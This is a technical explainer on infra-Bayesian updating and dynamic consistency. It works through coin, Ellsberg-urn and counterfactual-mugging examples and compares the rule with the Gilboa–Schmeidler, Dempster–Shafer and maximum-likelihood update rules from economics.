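Suppose the coin has come up heads, and the agent's policy is to say "tails" on tails. Then g pays 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, and tails had a probability of 1/2 in each. The update runs as follows:

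| Stage | COPY | REVERSE HEADS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | mass 1, b = 0 | mass 1, b = 0 |
| Cut down to heads | mass 0.5, b = 0 | mass 0.5, b = 0 |
| Add what tails would have brought | mass 0.5, b = 0.5 | mass 0.5, b = 0.25 |
| Subtract 0.25 from both constants | mass 0.5, b = 0.25 | mass 0.5, b = 0 |
| Divide everything by 0.5 | mass 1, b = 0.5 | mass 1, b = 0 |

The subtracted 0.25 is h(0 on heads, g off heads), the smaller of the two constants. An option that gives 1 on heads is worth min(1, 0.75) = 0.75 before the subtraction, so S = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

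On heads, saying "tails" pays 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "heads" pays the reverse. With COPY written first, the updated values are

"tails": min(0 + 0.5, 1 + 0) = 0.5

"heads": min(1 + 0.5, 0 + 0) = 0.

Prior-by-prior updating left a tie here. The masses are equal to those of the conditioned distributions, so only the constant of 0.5 for COPY breaks the tie. Multiplying the results by S and adding back 0.25 gives 0.5 for always saying "tails" and 0.25 for saying "heads" on heads, which match the worst-case values of those two policies before the flip.

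If the agent would instead have said "heads" on tails, it would have earned nothing there in COPY and still 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. After the first two operations the constants are 0 and 0.25. The smaller constant is 0, so there is nothing to subtract, and S is min(0.5, 0.75) − 0 = 0.5. The updated set is COPY with mass 1 and b = 0, and REVERSE HEADS with mass 1 and b = 0.5, so the constants have changed places. "Tails" scores min(0, 1.5) = 0 and "heads" scores min(1, 0.5) = 0.5, so the agent says "heads".

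The update also keeps the agent to its original plan in the two variations that misled the conditioning agent. If both environments pay a bonus of 0.1 for saying "heads" on heads, an agent that would say "tails" on tails values "heads" at 0.1 and "tails" at 0.5, so it says "tails", as planned. If the agent can randomise independently of the environment and says "heads" with probability x, the updated values are x + 0.5 in COPY and 1 − x in REVERSE HEADS. The lower of the two values is greatest at x = 1/4, the probability the agent would have chosen before the flip.

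### What the denominator measures

Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observation. The infra-Bayesian formula divides by S, the amount by which the worst case improves if the agent gets 1 instead of 0 after A, with payoffs outside A given by g. When the agent starts from an ordinary set of distributions, changing the payoff on A from 0 to 1 adds p(A) to the expected utility under each distribution p, so S lies between the smallest and largest p(A) in the set. Where it falls in that range depends on g.

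Ellsberg's urn shows how far it can move. Suppose the agent hears "not yellow", and let b again be the probability of blue, between 0 and 2/3, rather than the constant in a pair. Let yellow pay y. A bet that pays r on red and s on blue is then worth, before the announcement, the minimum over b of r/3 + bs + (2/3 − b)y. Putting this into the formula gives:

| Yellow pays | S | Updated value of red | Updated value of blue | Fair coin toss between them |
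|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1 over the set, and S takes both extremes. If yellow pays nothing, the worst case is an urn with as many yellow marbles as possible, but if yellow pays 1 and the agent gets 0 otherwise, the worst case is an urn with none.

The values rank plans and should not be read as probabilities. The value of 1 for red in the top row means that a bet on red secures as much as a guaranteed prize would, because the agent's worst case is an urn with no blue marbles. It does not mean that the agent is certain the marble is red. If the values were probabilities, the rows would contradict one another, since all of them follow the same announcement about the same urn. As rankings they are correct, because the agent bets on red if yellow loses and on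 blue if yellow wins. If yellow pays half the prize, the agent does best to toss a coin between red and blue, because yellow's payout then exactly offsets the lower chance of winning on an urn with fewer blue marbles and more yellow ones.

S can be zero, and then the update is undefined. Bayes' rule fails when the observation had a probability of zero, but the infra-Bayesian rule can fail even when some members of the set gave the observation a high probability. Suppose the coin example had a third environment, in which the coin always lands tails and the agent gets 0.2 whatever it says. When the agent sees heads, this environment becomes a pair with mass 0 and constant 0.2. The other constants are still 0.5 and 0.25, so getting 0 on heads and getting 1 on heads are both worth 0.2, and S is zero. The worst case is the environment where heads never comes up, so no answer on heads can improve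 it. The agent is therefore indifferent between its answers, just as it was indifferent before the flip between plans that differ only on heads.

An environment the agent cannot be in still influences its choice, because the agent judges its policy as a whole and a bad outcome on tails limits what that policy can guarantee. Prior-by-prior updating would have deleted this environment. If the third environment yields 0.4 instead of 0.2, the limit is higher, S is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, and the agent again prefers to say "tails".

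### Setting the off-event payoff to zero

The agent could avoid all questions about other branches by always using g = 0, so that no utility moves into the constants. For an ordinary set, the updated value of f is then the lowest p(A)E_p[f|A] over the set, divided by the lowest p(A). This value doesn't depend on what the agent would have received on other branches, so the agent has in effect stopped caring about them. In the coin example, it values both answers at 0 after heads, so they tie again.

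This rule still differs from conditioning each distribution separately (prior-by-prior updating), because it keeps the masses. In the urn, it gives red a value of 1, whereas prior-by-prior updating gives 1/3. It is also the right rule when the other branches pay nothing, as in the urn version where yellow loses.

Setting g = 0 is not neutral either, because zero is the lowest utility and so every other branch is treated as the worst possible outcome. The distributions that gave A the least probability then tend to supply the worst case, which is how q determined the choice between f and f′ earlier. Setting g = 1 treats every other branch as the best possible outcome, and the worst case then tends to come from the distributions that gave A the most probability. If an agent ignores its other branches, g = 1 is arguably the more sensible setting, since it gives the most influence to the distributions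 that predicted best. Neither setting makes the agent follow its plan unless it happens to match the payoff on the other branches.

### Why the result is no longer a set of probabilities

Infra-Bayesians call an ordinary set of probabilities *crisp*. In a crisp set, every pair that matters has mass 1 and constant 0. Restricting the measures to A leaves each pair with its own mass, p(A), and its own constant, the expected utility off A. The update applies the same subtraction and the same division to every pair, so it can restore mass 1 and constant 0 to all of them only if their masses are equal and their constants are equal. This happens when every distribution assigns A the same probability and yields the same expected utility off A, in which case the update agrees with prior-by-prior updating. In the coin example, the masses are equal but the constants are not.

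No set of probabilities can reproduce the updated values in the coin example, because with an ordinary set, halving all of an option's payoffs halves its worst-case expected utility. After the update on heads, for an agent that says "tails" on tails, the answer "tails" is worth min(0.5, 1) = 0.5. Halving its payoffs lowers the one in REVERSE HEADS from 1 to 0.5, but the answer is still worth min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. The agent already has 0.5 in COPY, so raising its payoff in REVERSE HEADS above 0.5 doesn't improve the worst case.

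Exceptions occur even when the masses and constants differ. In the urn where yellow pays 1, a bet that pays r on red and s on blue has an updated value of r/3 + 2s/3 whenever s is at most 1, because the worst case is always the urn with sixty blue marbles. The agent therefore values these bets as if it had a single probability for blue, although it began with a wide range.

In line with Epstein and Le Breton's theorem, infra-Bayesianism allows updated preferences to be of a different kind from the original ones. It enlarges the class of objects so that updating any member gives another member, and every result then has to hold for the larger class. Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* over their own introduction because their notation is obsolete. *Fundamentals* uses crisp sets for most of its length and introduces more general objects,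 called *contributions* and *supracontributions*, only in its last part, to treat problems in which something predicts what the agent will do.

### Learning several things in turn

An agent that updates on A and then on B should end up where it would have been had it learned both at once, and it does if it uses the same g throughout. This follows from applying the formula for B to the values that came out of the update on A. Each of those values is an old plan's value minus a shared amount, divided by a shared S. The shared amount cancels in the formula's subtractions, and S cancels in its division. This leaves the original formula for a single update on "A and B", with f applying where both hold and g applying everywhere else, so the order of the observations makes no difference.

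If the agent updates on A using g and then on B using a different payoff g′, the result is still a single update on "A and B", with an off-event payoff of g in states outside A and g′ in states inside A but outside B. An agent with a fixed plan has one payoff for every state, so g and g′ agree wherever both matter.

The same algebra covers evidence that does not rule out any state, such as a report from an unreliable witness. Let L be the probability of getting the report in each state. Then Lf + (1 − L)g replaces "f on A, g off A", and the rest of the formula stays the same. If a second report is independent of the first given the state, the two likelihoods multiply, as they do for a Bayesian.

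### A prior over several hypotheses

So far the agent has had one set, but a learning agent has many hypotheses, and in infra-Bayesianism each hypothesis is itself a set. On AXRP, Kosoy describes combining them by taking the worst case inside each hypothesis and then averaging these worst cases using a prior. If hypothesis i has prior weight w_i and gives f the worst-case value h_i(f), then the combined value h(f) is the sum of w_i h_i(f). This is equivalent to taking the worst case over one large set, whose members are formed by choosing one point from each hypothesis and averaging the points with the prior weights.

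Write S_i for the stake on A under hypothesis i. The numerator of the update formula for h is a weighted sum of the numerators for the separate hypotheses, and each of those is S_i times the hypothesis's own updated value. The updated value of f is therefore

(sum of w_i S_i × updated value of f under i) / (sum of w_i S_i).

So the agent can update each hypothesis separately and give it a new weight proportional to w_i S_i. If each hypothesis is a single distribution, S_i is the probability it gave to A, and the reweighting is Bayes' theorem.

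When the hypotheses are sets, their weights depend on more than how well each one predicted the observation. Suppose the agent gives equal prior weight to the hypothesis that the urn is Ellsberg's and the hypothesis that it holds thirty marbles of each colour. Under the second hypothesis, the stake on "not yellow" is 2/3 whatever yellow pays. After the announcement, the weight of Ellsberg's urn is 1/3 if yellow pays nothing, 1/2 if yellow pays half the prize, and 3/5 if yellow pays the full prize, even though the evidence is the same in all three cases. The weights also reflect how much the agent's choice can matter under each hypothesis, so they should not be read as degrees of belief.

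The environment in which the coin always lands tails and the reward is 0.2 made the update fail when it belonged to the agent's only set, because it left nothing at stake on heads. If it is instead a separate hypothesis with its own prior weight, its stake on heads is zero, so its new weight is zero. The agent then chooses as if it had only COPY and REVERSE HEADS to consider, and if it says "tails" on tails, it also says "tails" on heads. The whole update fails only if every hypothesis with positive prior weight leaves nothing at stake.

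## Why must the off-history policy be fixed, and not only a payoff?

To update on an event A, an agent needs g, the payoff it would have received had A not occurred. In the urn problem, the terms of the bet give g directly, because they include what yellow pays. Finding g is harder for an agent that alternates between acting and observing. Its utility function assigns a number to every complete history, but doesn't determine which history would have happened had A not occurred, because that depends partly on what the agent would have done.

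In the coin example, the utility function is the reward. It assigns 1 to the history in which the coin shows tails and the agent says "tails" in COPY, and 0 to the history in which the agent says "heads" there. Both are off-history once the coin has shown heads. With the same utility function, the constant for COPY is 0.5 if the agent would have said "tails" and 0 if it would have said "heads". So the update for an interacting agent takes three arguments: the observed history, the utility function and the off-history policy.

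### Partial policies

A *partial policy* assigns actions to some histories and leaves the rest open. If it assigns an action after a given history, it must also assign one at every earlier point in that history, and those assigned actions must match the ones in the history. A partial policy therefore assigns no action after any history in which the agent has departed from it.

The off-history policy only needs to cover histories that the agent's own policy could have led to. Suppose an agent turned left and then saw a river. It must specify what it would have done if it had turned left and seen a road. It can leave out what it would have done after turning right, because a policy of turning left rules out those histories. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, the fifth part of Gelb's sequence, therefore treats a policy as a function from strings of observations to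 actions, without the agent's own past actions as inputs. If there are ten decisions and two possible observations between consecutive decisions, a policy has 1,023 entries.

From here on, h denotes the observed history, not the worst-case value function. An off-history policy σ assigns actions everywhere except after h, and on the way to h it takes the actions that h contains. A *continuation* τ assigns actions from h onwards. Together they form a complete policy σ•τ, which follows τ after h and σ everywhere else. In the coin example, if h is "heads", σ is the answer on tails and τ is the answer on heads.

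### Belief functions

An environment and a policy together produce one probability distribution over histories. An agent with a set of environments has a set of distributions for each policy it might follow. A *belief function* Θ generalises this by mapping each policy π to a set Θ(π) of a-measures over histories. (Dempster–Shafer theory uses the same name for a different object.)

For the policy of always saying "tails", the set contains two pairs, both with a constant of 0:

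- In COPY, the measure puts weight 1/2 on "coin shows heads, reward 0" and 1/2 on "coin shows tails, reward 1".
- In REVERSE HEADS, it puts weight 1/2 on "coin shows heads, reward 1" and 1/2 on "coin shows tails, reward 0.5".

For any payoff function f on histories, write

Θ(π)[f] = min over (m, b) in Θ(π) of m(f) + b.

If we replace f with the utility function U, this is the worst-case value of the policy, and the four policies in the coin example keep their earlier values.

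A belief function Θ also covers partial policies. Under a partial policy σ, each history stops where σ runs out of instructions, and Θ(σ) contains a-measures over these stopping points. If σ only instructs the agent to say "tails" on tails, half the weight in each environment stops at "coin shows heads". It is enough to specify Θ for complete policies, because Θ(σ) can be found by taking every complete policy that extends σ, cutting its histories back to the stopping points, and pooling the results, together with their mixtures and limits.

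*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which gives the current formulation, calls a map from policies to sets a *law*. The simplest laws come from a set of ordinary environments. Such a law maps each policy to the closed convex hull of the distributions that the policy produces in those environments. Unlike these laws, belief functions can have measures that carry constants, which an agent needs after it has updated, and sets that depend on the policy in ways that no set of ordinary environments could produce.

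### The update

Suppose the agent has observed h and has an off-history policy σ. For each continuation τ, it looks up the set for the complete policy σ•τ. It then updates each pair in that set as it would for an event, adding to the constant m(U off h), the expected utility of the histories that do not begin with h. It also deletes h from the front of each remaining history, so that only the future is left. The updated belief function Θ′ assigns to τ the set of pairs

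(1/S) × (m cut down to h, b + m(U off h) − K), for (m, b) in Θ(σ•τ),

with

K = Θ(σ)[0 on h, U off h]

S = max over τ of Θ(σ•τ)[1 on h, U off h] − K.

K is the value of the whole policy if everything after h were worth 0, under the least favourable continuation. The first term of S is the policy's value if everything after h were worth 1, under the most favourable continuation. As before, S is a scale factor, not a probability, and must be positive.

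In the coin example, the continuations make no difference to K or S, because saying "heads" rather than "tails" when the coin shows heads does not change the probability of heads or the reward on tails. The formula then reduces to the earlier update on an event, with g as the payoff σ would have earned. The maximum over continuations matters only when the agent's behaviour after h can affect what happens elsewhere.

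All continuations share the same K and S, even though each has its own set.

### Why the updated agent agrees with its plan

After the update, the agent evaluates a future by putting h back in front of it and applying U. The updated value of a continuation is then

Θ′(τ)[U] = min over (m, b) in Θ(σ•τ) of (1/S) × (m(U on h) + b + m(U off h) − K).

The two terms with m add up to m(U), the expected utility of the complete policy. K and S are the same for every pair, so they can come outside the minimum. Rearranging gives

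Θ(σ•τ)[U] = K + S × Θ′(τ)[U].

As with the update on an event, only the last factor depends on τ, so the agent ranks continuations after h exactly as it ranked the complete policies containing them. This is the dynamic consistency theorem for belief functions. It applies both to the next action and to whole continuations, which may contain many further decisions.

The off-history policy σ is the same on both sides of the comparison. An agent can satisfy the theorem on every branch and still follow a poor policy. To see this in the coin example, reduce what REVERSE HEADS pays for saying "tails" on tails from 0.5 to 0.4, and leave the other rewards alone:

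| Answer on tails | Answer on heads | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Suppose an agent expects to say "heads" on whichever side of the coin it does not see. If the coin shows heads, saying "heads" gives a policy worth 0.25 and saying "tails" gives one worth 0, so it says "heads". If the coin shows tails, saying "heads" is again worth 0.25 and saying "tails" is worth 0.2, so it says "heads" again. Its worst case is therefore 0.25, while always saying "tails" would give 0.5. The agent would have to change both answers at once to get 0.5, but each update compares only policies that give the same answer on the other side of the coin. Two players with the same goal can get stuck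 in the worse of two equilibria for the same reason, since neither can improve the result by changing only their own choice.

This cannot happen if σ comes from a policy that was optimal at the start. If some continuation did better after h than the optimal policy's own continuation, combining it with σ would give a complete policy better than the optimal one. So an agent that updates with the off-history part of an optimal policy always has an optimal policy to continue with. This argument doesn't establish whether a real agent could know that policy.

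### Updating more than once

An agent that updates on h, and later on a further stretch of history h′, needs an off-history policy for each step. The first policy, σ, covers the branches that h ruled out. The second, σ′, covers the branches that were still open after h but that h′ ruled out. As with events, the two updates give the same result as a single update on the whole history with the glued policy σ•σ′.

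To see this at work, go back to the original rewards and add a spinner. When the coin shows heads, and before the agent answers, the spinner lands on red with probability 1/4 or on green with probability 3/4, independently of the environment. The agent says "tails" on tails, and it would also say "tails" on green. It has seen heads and then red:

| Stage | COPY | REVERSE HEADS |
|---|---|---|
| After the update on heads | mass 1, b = 0.5 | mass 1, b = 0 |
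| Cut down to red | mass 0.25, b = 0.5 | mass 0.25, b = 0 |
| Add what green would have brought | mass 0.25, b = 0.5 | mass 0.25, b = 0.75 |
| Subtract 0.5 from both constants | mass 0.25, b = 0 | mass 0.25, b = 0.25 |
| Divide everything by 0.25 | mass 1, b = 0 | mass 1, b = 1 |

Saying "heads" now scores min(1 + 0, 0 + 1) = 1, and saying "tails" scores min(0 + 0, 1 + 1) = 0, so the agent says "heads" on red. It says "heads" a quarter of the time when the coin shows heads, which was the best probability for an agent that could randomise.

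If the agent would instead have said "heads" on green, the last line of the table would be b = 5 for COPY and b = 0 for REVERSE HEADS. "Tails" would then score 1 and "heads" 0, so the agent's answer on red would reverse. What it would have said on green therefore matters as much here as what it would have said on tails.

A single update on "heads, then red" gives the same final line. Its scale factor is 0.125, which is the 0.5 from the first update times the 0.25 from the second, just as the probability of two observations is the probability of the first times the conditional probability of the second given the first.

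The agent can discard the original tree after each update, but then it cannot revise what it assumed it would do on the branches it left behind. When it updated on heads, it calculated the constant of 0.5 for COPY on the assumption that it would have said "tails" on tails. If it later concludes that it would have said "heads" instead, it cannot correct the constants from the updated belief function alone and has to start again from the original one.

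### When the other branch responds to the policy

The branches of the coin example affect each other only because the agent considers the worst case. An agent certain of being in COPY could ignore what it would have said on tails. In some other problems, off-history payoffs matter even though each policy leads to a single known distribution, because something in the environment responds to the policy itself.

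The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

The agent loses $100 if it pays and nothing if it refuses. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* notes that the two best-known decision theories both recommend refusing. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, and paying now causes only a loss. Evidential decision theory picks the action with the highest expected utility given that the agent takes it, and since the agent already knows that the coin landed heads, that action is refusing. Before the flip, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of −$100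 plus half of $10,000), while a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero.

An agent with a single probability distribution normally carries out its plan by conditioning, because the off-history term is the same for both options and cancels. Here it does not cancel, since the payoff on tails is $10,000 for an agent that pays on heads and $0 for one that refuses. This does not violate Savage's P2, because P2 compares plans with the same payoffs off A, and any two plans here that differ on heads also differ on tails.

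No fixed payoff g can describe this problem, but a belief function can, because the update looks up the set for the complete policy each time. To run the update, put the payoffs on a scale from 0 for losing $100 to 1 for gaining $10,000, so that $0 is worth about 0.01:

| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution from heads | 0 | 0.005 |
| Contribution from tails | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Value before the flip | 0.5 | 0.01 |
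| Updated value after heads | 0.498 | 0.005 |

K is 0.005, the contribution from tails under the less favourable continuation. If everything after heads were worth 1, an agent that pays would get a total of 1, and subtracting K gives an S of 0.995. S is larger than the 1/2 probability of heads because it also counts what the agent's answer can change on tails. The updated agent pays, as it would have planned to.

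This example also shows why every continuation must share one K and one S. If the agent rescaled the sets for "pay" and "refuse" separately, it would subtract 0.5 from the first and 0.005 from the second, and divide both by 0.5. Paying would then be worth 0 and refusing 0.01, as under ordinary conditioning, so the agent would refuse.

In this problem, the agent has no decision to make on tails, so the off-history policy is trivial. Its answer on heads matters because of how it affects the payoff on tails. A small change makes the off-history policy matter too. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and on tails also gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would pay on both sides. Before the flip, paying on both sides is worth $4,900, paying on one side is worth −$50, and paying on neither is worth $0. After heads, an agent that would pay on tails should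 pay, and an agent that would refuse on tails should refuse. The right answer again depends on the off-history policy, even though the agent is uncertain only about a fair coin.

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* suspected that the framework might just be evidential decision theory. The reply was that the two agree on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box with $1 million only if it predicts that the agent will leave a visible $1,000 behind. They differ on counterfactual mugging, where an agent following *updateless decision theory* pays even after losing the coin flip, because it acts on the policy that was best before it observed anything.

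### Turning a predictor into a set of environments

An ordinary environment reacts to actions as they happen and has no access to the policy behind them. Infra-Bayesians can still describe a predictor with a set of ordinary environments, by including one for each prediction it might make. The mugging needs two, one in which the predictor expects the agent to pay and one in which it expects the agent to refuse. With only this set, the worst case could be one in which the predictor is wrong. To exclude that, infra-Bayesians end the history with an infinite reward, called *Nirvana*, whenever the agent does something the prediction rules out. The worst case never includes a chance of infinite reward, so only environments in which the predictor is right count.

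Nirvana requires an extra step at the start of the update, which removes every a-measure that gives Nirvana positive probability off-history. Otherwise, the agent would have to add an infinite amount to a constant. Removing these a-measures does not change any values, because they could never have been the worst case.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* replaces infinite reward with missing probability. It works with losses between 0 and 1, and the agent minimises its largest expected loss. When an action contradicts the prediction, the probability of that history simply disappears and contributes no loss. A measure whose total weight is at most 1 is called a *contribution*. In the mugging, losing $100 has a loss of 1, getting nothing has a loss of about 0.99, and getting $10,000 has a loss of 0. The calculation is then:

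| Agent's policy | Expected loss if the predictor expects "pay" | Expected loss if the predictor expects "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When the predictor expects "refuse" but the agent pays, the half of the probability on heads disappears, leaving only half of 0.99 from tails. Both policies do worst when the prediction is correct, and in that case paying has the lower loss.

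Both devices rely on the agent having some chance to disprove a wrong prediction. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and a perfect predictor fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone on seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, the large box is empty, so the agent can't show what it would have done with a full one, and the wrong prediction stays in the set. The agent's lowest achievable worst-case loss is then 0.999, whereas a policy of taking only the large box when it is full has a loss of 0 when the predictor is right.

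A condition called *pseudocausality* rules this out. Roughly, it requires every suboptimal policy to differ from every optimal one in some situation that can arise under the suboptimal policy. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* proves that when a problem meets this condition and the agent faces it repeatedly, policies that become optimal for the set of environments as the agent grows more patient also become optimal for the original problem. Counterfactual mugging meets the condition, but the transparent problem does not. Adding a little noise helps because, if the predictor fills the box by mistake with probability ε in each round, the chance that the agent never gets to prove it wrong in n rounds is (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

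These results are about choosing a policy at the start. The sequence does not discuss updating, as a commenter on the post observes, and its contributions could not represent the result of every update. Halving every loss halves the worst case over a set of contributions, as it does for an ordinary set of probabilities, but it does not halve the updated values in the coin example. An agent that wants to update therefore still has to keep track of a separate constant.

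### Choosing a whole policy at the start

One can define the belief function directly, without turning the predictor into a set of ordinary environments, by letting Θ(π) contain what would happen to an agent that follows π. In the transparent problem, the set for a policy that takes one full box contains only the history in which the box is full and the agent takes it. The set includes no misprediction, and the update works as before.

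This generalises to any set of environments that may respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. For each policy π, let Θ(π) contain the distribution that each environment produces when the agent follows π, paired with a constant of 0. Then the policies that maximise Θ(π)[U] are exactly those with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set. If the set contains only one environment, maximising Θ(π)[U] is the same as following updateless decision theory.

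The two rankings are equal almost by definition. Turning the collected distributions into a proper belief function means adding mixtures, limits and redundant pairs, none of which changes a worst case, and then applying the same shift and positive scale factor to all policies. It is harder to show that the result is well behaved enough for a best policy to exist and for updates to work.

That part requires a continuity condition, which says that a change to the policy in the very distant future must have only a small effect on what happens now, uniformly across the set. A predictor that fills a box if it expects the agent to take one box for the next hundred rounds satisfies the condition. A predictor that fills it only if the agent will take one box in every round forever violates it, because a change in the policy at round one million would empty the box today. *Proof Section to an Introduction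 to Credal Sets* proves that sets of ordinary environments always generate continuous laws, so they never cause this difficulty.

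## How did economists reach dynamically consistent updating?

The infra-Bayesian update compares plans that differ only after the observed event A and share a payoff g if A does not occur. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already used this comparison to define a family of update rules in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, a 1991 working paper published in a journal in 1993. But they fixed g in advance instead of taking it from the agent's plan. Hanany and Klibanoff's 2007 rules do depend on the plan, and they reach consistency by dropping some of the agent's distributions, whereas infra-Bayesians keep them all and attach constants to them.

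### A fixed payoff for the other branches

*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) describes the 1993 construction, in which each updating rule fixes an option g. After observing A, the agent ranks f above f′ if, before the observation, it ranked "f on A, g off A" above "f′ on A, g off A". For an agent with a set of probabilities, different choices of g lead to different rules. Because g stays the same from one problem to the next, the ranking after A depends only on what the options pay on A. These rules therefore satisfy consequentialism, so they cannot also be dynamically consistent for an agent with Ellsberg's preferences.

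Gilboa and Schmeidler stated their best-known rules for *capacities*. A capacity v assigns each event a number between 0 and 1, and never assigns an event a lower number than any part of it. Unlike probabilities, the numbers for two mutually exclusive events need not add up to the number for "one or the other". A set of probabilities yields a capacity if we define v(B) as the lowest probability of B in the set, which is also the maximin value of a bet that pays 1 on B. In Ellsberg's urn, v(blue) and v(yellow) are both 0, but v(blue or yellow) is 2/3.

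Two of these rules follow from the infra-Bayesian formula when g is a constant. Suppose f is a bet on B, and g is the best possible outcome, so g = 1. The plan then pays 1 unless A occurs without B, and the updated value of the bet is

[v(B or not A) − v(not A)] / [1 − v(not A)].

This is the *Dempster–Shafer rule*, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer had introduced for combining evidence. If g is instead the worst outcome, so g = 0, the updated value is

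v(B and A) / v(A).

This looks like Bayes' rule with v in place of the probability. *Consequentialism and dynamic consistency in updating ambiguous beliefs* calls it the naive Bayes rule, and statisticians call it the Geometric rule. It divides by the lowest probability of A in the set, while the Dempster–Shafer rule divides by the highest.

Pires reports that Gilboa and Schmeidler thought it suited an agent that dislikes uncertainty to assume that any other observation would have brought the best outcome. Such an agent treats every observation as a disappointment. They called this attitude pessimistic, but the resulting Dempster–Shafer rule doesn't necessarily give low values. In the urn, after "not yellow", it gives a bet on blue a value of 2/3, while prior-by-prior updating gives it 0.

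### Maximum likelihood

For some sets, the Dempster–Shafer rule gives the same values as maximum likelihood updating, which conditions only the distributions that made A most probable. As Hanany and Klibanoff report the result, the set must be the *core* of a convex capacity. This means that it contains every distribution that gives each event B at least v(B), and that v satisfies

v(B or D) + v(B and D) ≥ v(B) + v(D)

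for all events B and D.

Because "not A" is part of the event "B or not A", convexity guarantees that some distribution in the core gives both events their lowest probabilities at once. This distribution makes A as probable as possible, so maximum likelihood updating keeps it, and its conditional probability for B is the Dempster–Shafer value. No other distribution that survives the update gives B a lower conditional probability, because they all give "not A" the same probability and none gives "B or not A" a lower one.

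Ellsberg's urn meets this condition, but a simple problem in statistics does not. Suppose the agent has no opinion about which of two hypotheses is true, so its set contains every weighting of them. It then observes something that had a 99% chance under the first hypothesis and a 1% chance under the second. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the distribution that already gave the first hypothesis probability 1. The Dempster–Shafer rule is slightly less extreme and makes a bet on the first hypothesis worth 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. Under the naive Bayes rule and prior-by-prior updating, a bet on either hypothesis is still worth 0.

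*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) reports that this last problem is general, in that an agent with no prior information cannot learn by prior-by-prior updating or by the Geometric rule, however strong its data. In *Updating confidence in beliefs*, Hill (2022) proposes a rule meant to avoid both this failure and the leap to certainty. The agent keeps only the conditional beliefs in which it is more confident. Prior-by-prior and maximum likelihood updating are both special cases of Hill's rule.

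### Prior-by-prior updating also assumes a payoff

Pires characterises prior-by-prior updating by an axiom that contains an assumption about the other branches, though the rule itself seems to make none. If the agent is indifferent between f and a sure payoff y after observing A, the axiom requires that it was indifferent beforehand between y and the plan "f on A, y off A". When every distribution in the set gives A positive probability, the axiom holds exactly when the agent conditions each of them on A.

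To see why, write the axiom as an equation for a maximin agent:

min over p in C of { p(A)E_p[f|A] + (1 − p(A))y } = y.

Subtracting y from both sides leaves the minimum of p(A)(E_p[f|A] − y), which must be zero. Since every p(A) is positive, this happens only if y is the lowest conditional expectation of f in the set. So an agent that updates prior by prior behaves as if each option, had A not occurred, would have paid that option's own updated value. The assumed payoff changes from one option to the next, and for this reason no single g can reproduce the rule. For the urn after "not yellow", the rules compare as follows:

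| Rule | Assumed payoff on yellow | Value of red | Value of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster–Shafer | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Naive Bayes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prior-by-prior | The option's own updated value | 1/3 | 0 |

The Dempster–Shafer rule leads to the planned bet if yellow wins, and the naive Bayes rule leads to it if yellow loses. *Consequentialism and dynamic consistency in updating ambiguous beliefs* derives each rule from a weakened form of dynamic consistency, called upper-constrained for Dempster–Shafer and lower-constrained for naive Bayes. For the core of a convex capacity, the worst distribution for a plan depends only on the order in which the plan ranks the states, so the exact size of g doesn't matter as long as g stays above, or below, everything the agent could get on A. The Dempster–Shafer rule follows the plan when g is above, and the naive Bayes rule follows it when g is below.

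Between the extremes, both rules can fail. If yellow pays half the prize, the agent's best plan is to toss a coin between red and blue. After learning "not yellow", the agent would bet on blue under the Dempster–Shafer rule and on red under the naive Bayes rule.

In the coin example, no constant g works. Tails had probability 1/2 in both COPY and REVERSE HEADS, so a constant payoff on tails adds the same amount in each environment and does not break the tie on heads. The agent needs a g that equals 1 on tails in COPY and 0.5 on tails in REVERSE HEADS. Gilboa and Schmeidler's family includes this g, but only the agent's own plan gives a reason to pick it.

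### Who had the consistent rule first?

When Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020, they wrote that they had not found its consistent update rule anywhere else. The rule works on pairs, each made up of a distribution and some extra data. Kosoy later wrote that the correct rule does appear in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 article. She said the article treats beliefs as orderings of actions and uses neither these pairs nor infra-Bayesianism's value functions, but reaches an equivalent result. She described the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism as combining sets of probabilities with the theory of agents that learn from rewards.

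She is right about the formula, since for any given g, the 1993 construction ranks the agent's options exactly as the infra-Bayesian update does. But she arguably concedes too much, because a rule with a fixed g is not dynamically consistent.

Mark Machina and David Schmeidler supplied the missing rule in 1992, adapting Machina's earlier proposal for lotteries with known probabilities. As Hanany and Klibanoff describe the rule, g is whatever the agent's chosen plan would have yielded if A had not occurred. They applied it to agents that assign a single probability to each event but need not maximise expected utility. The infra-Bayesian update on an event applies the same rule to an agent with a set of probabilities.

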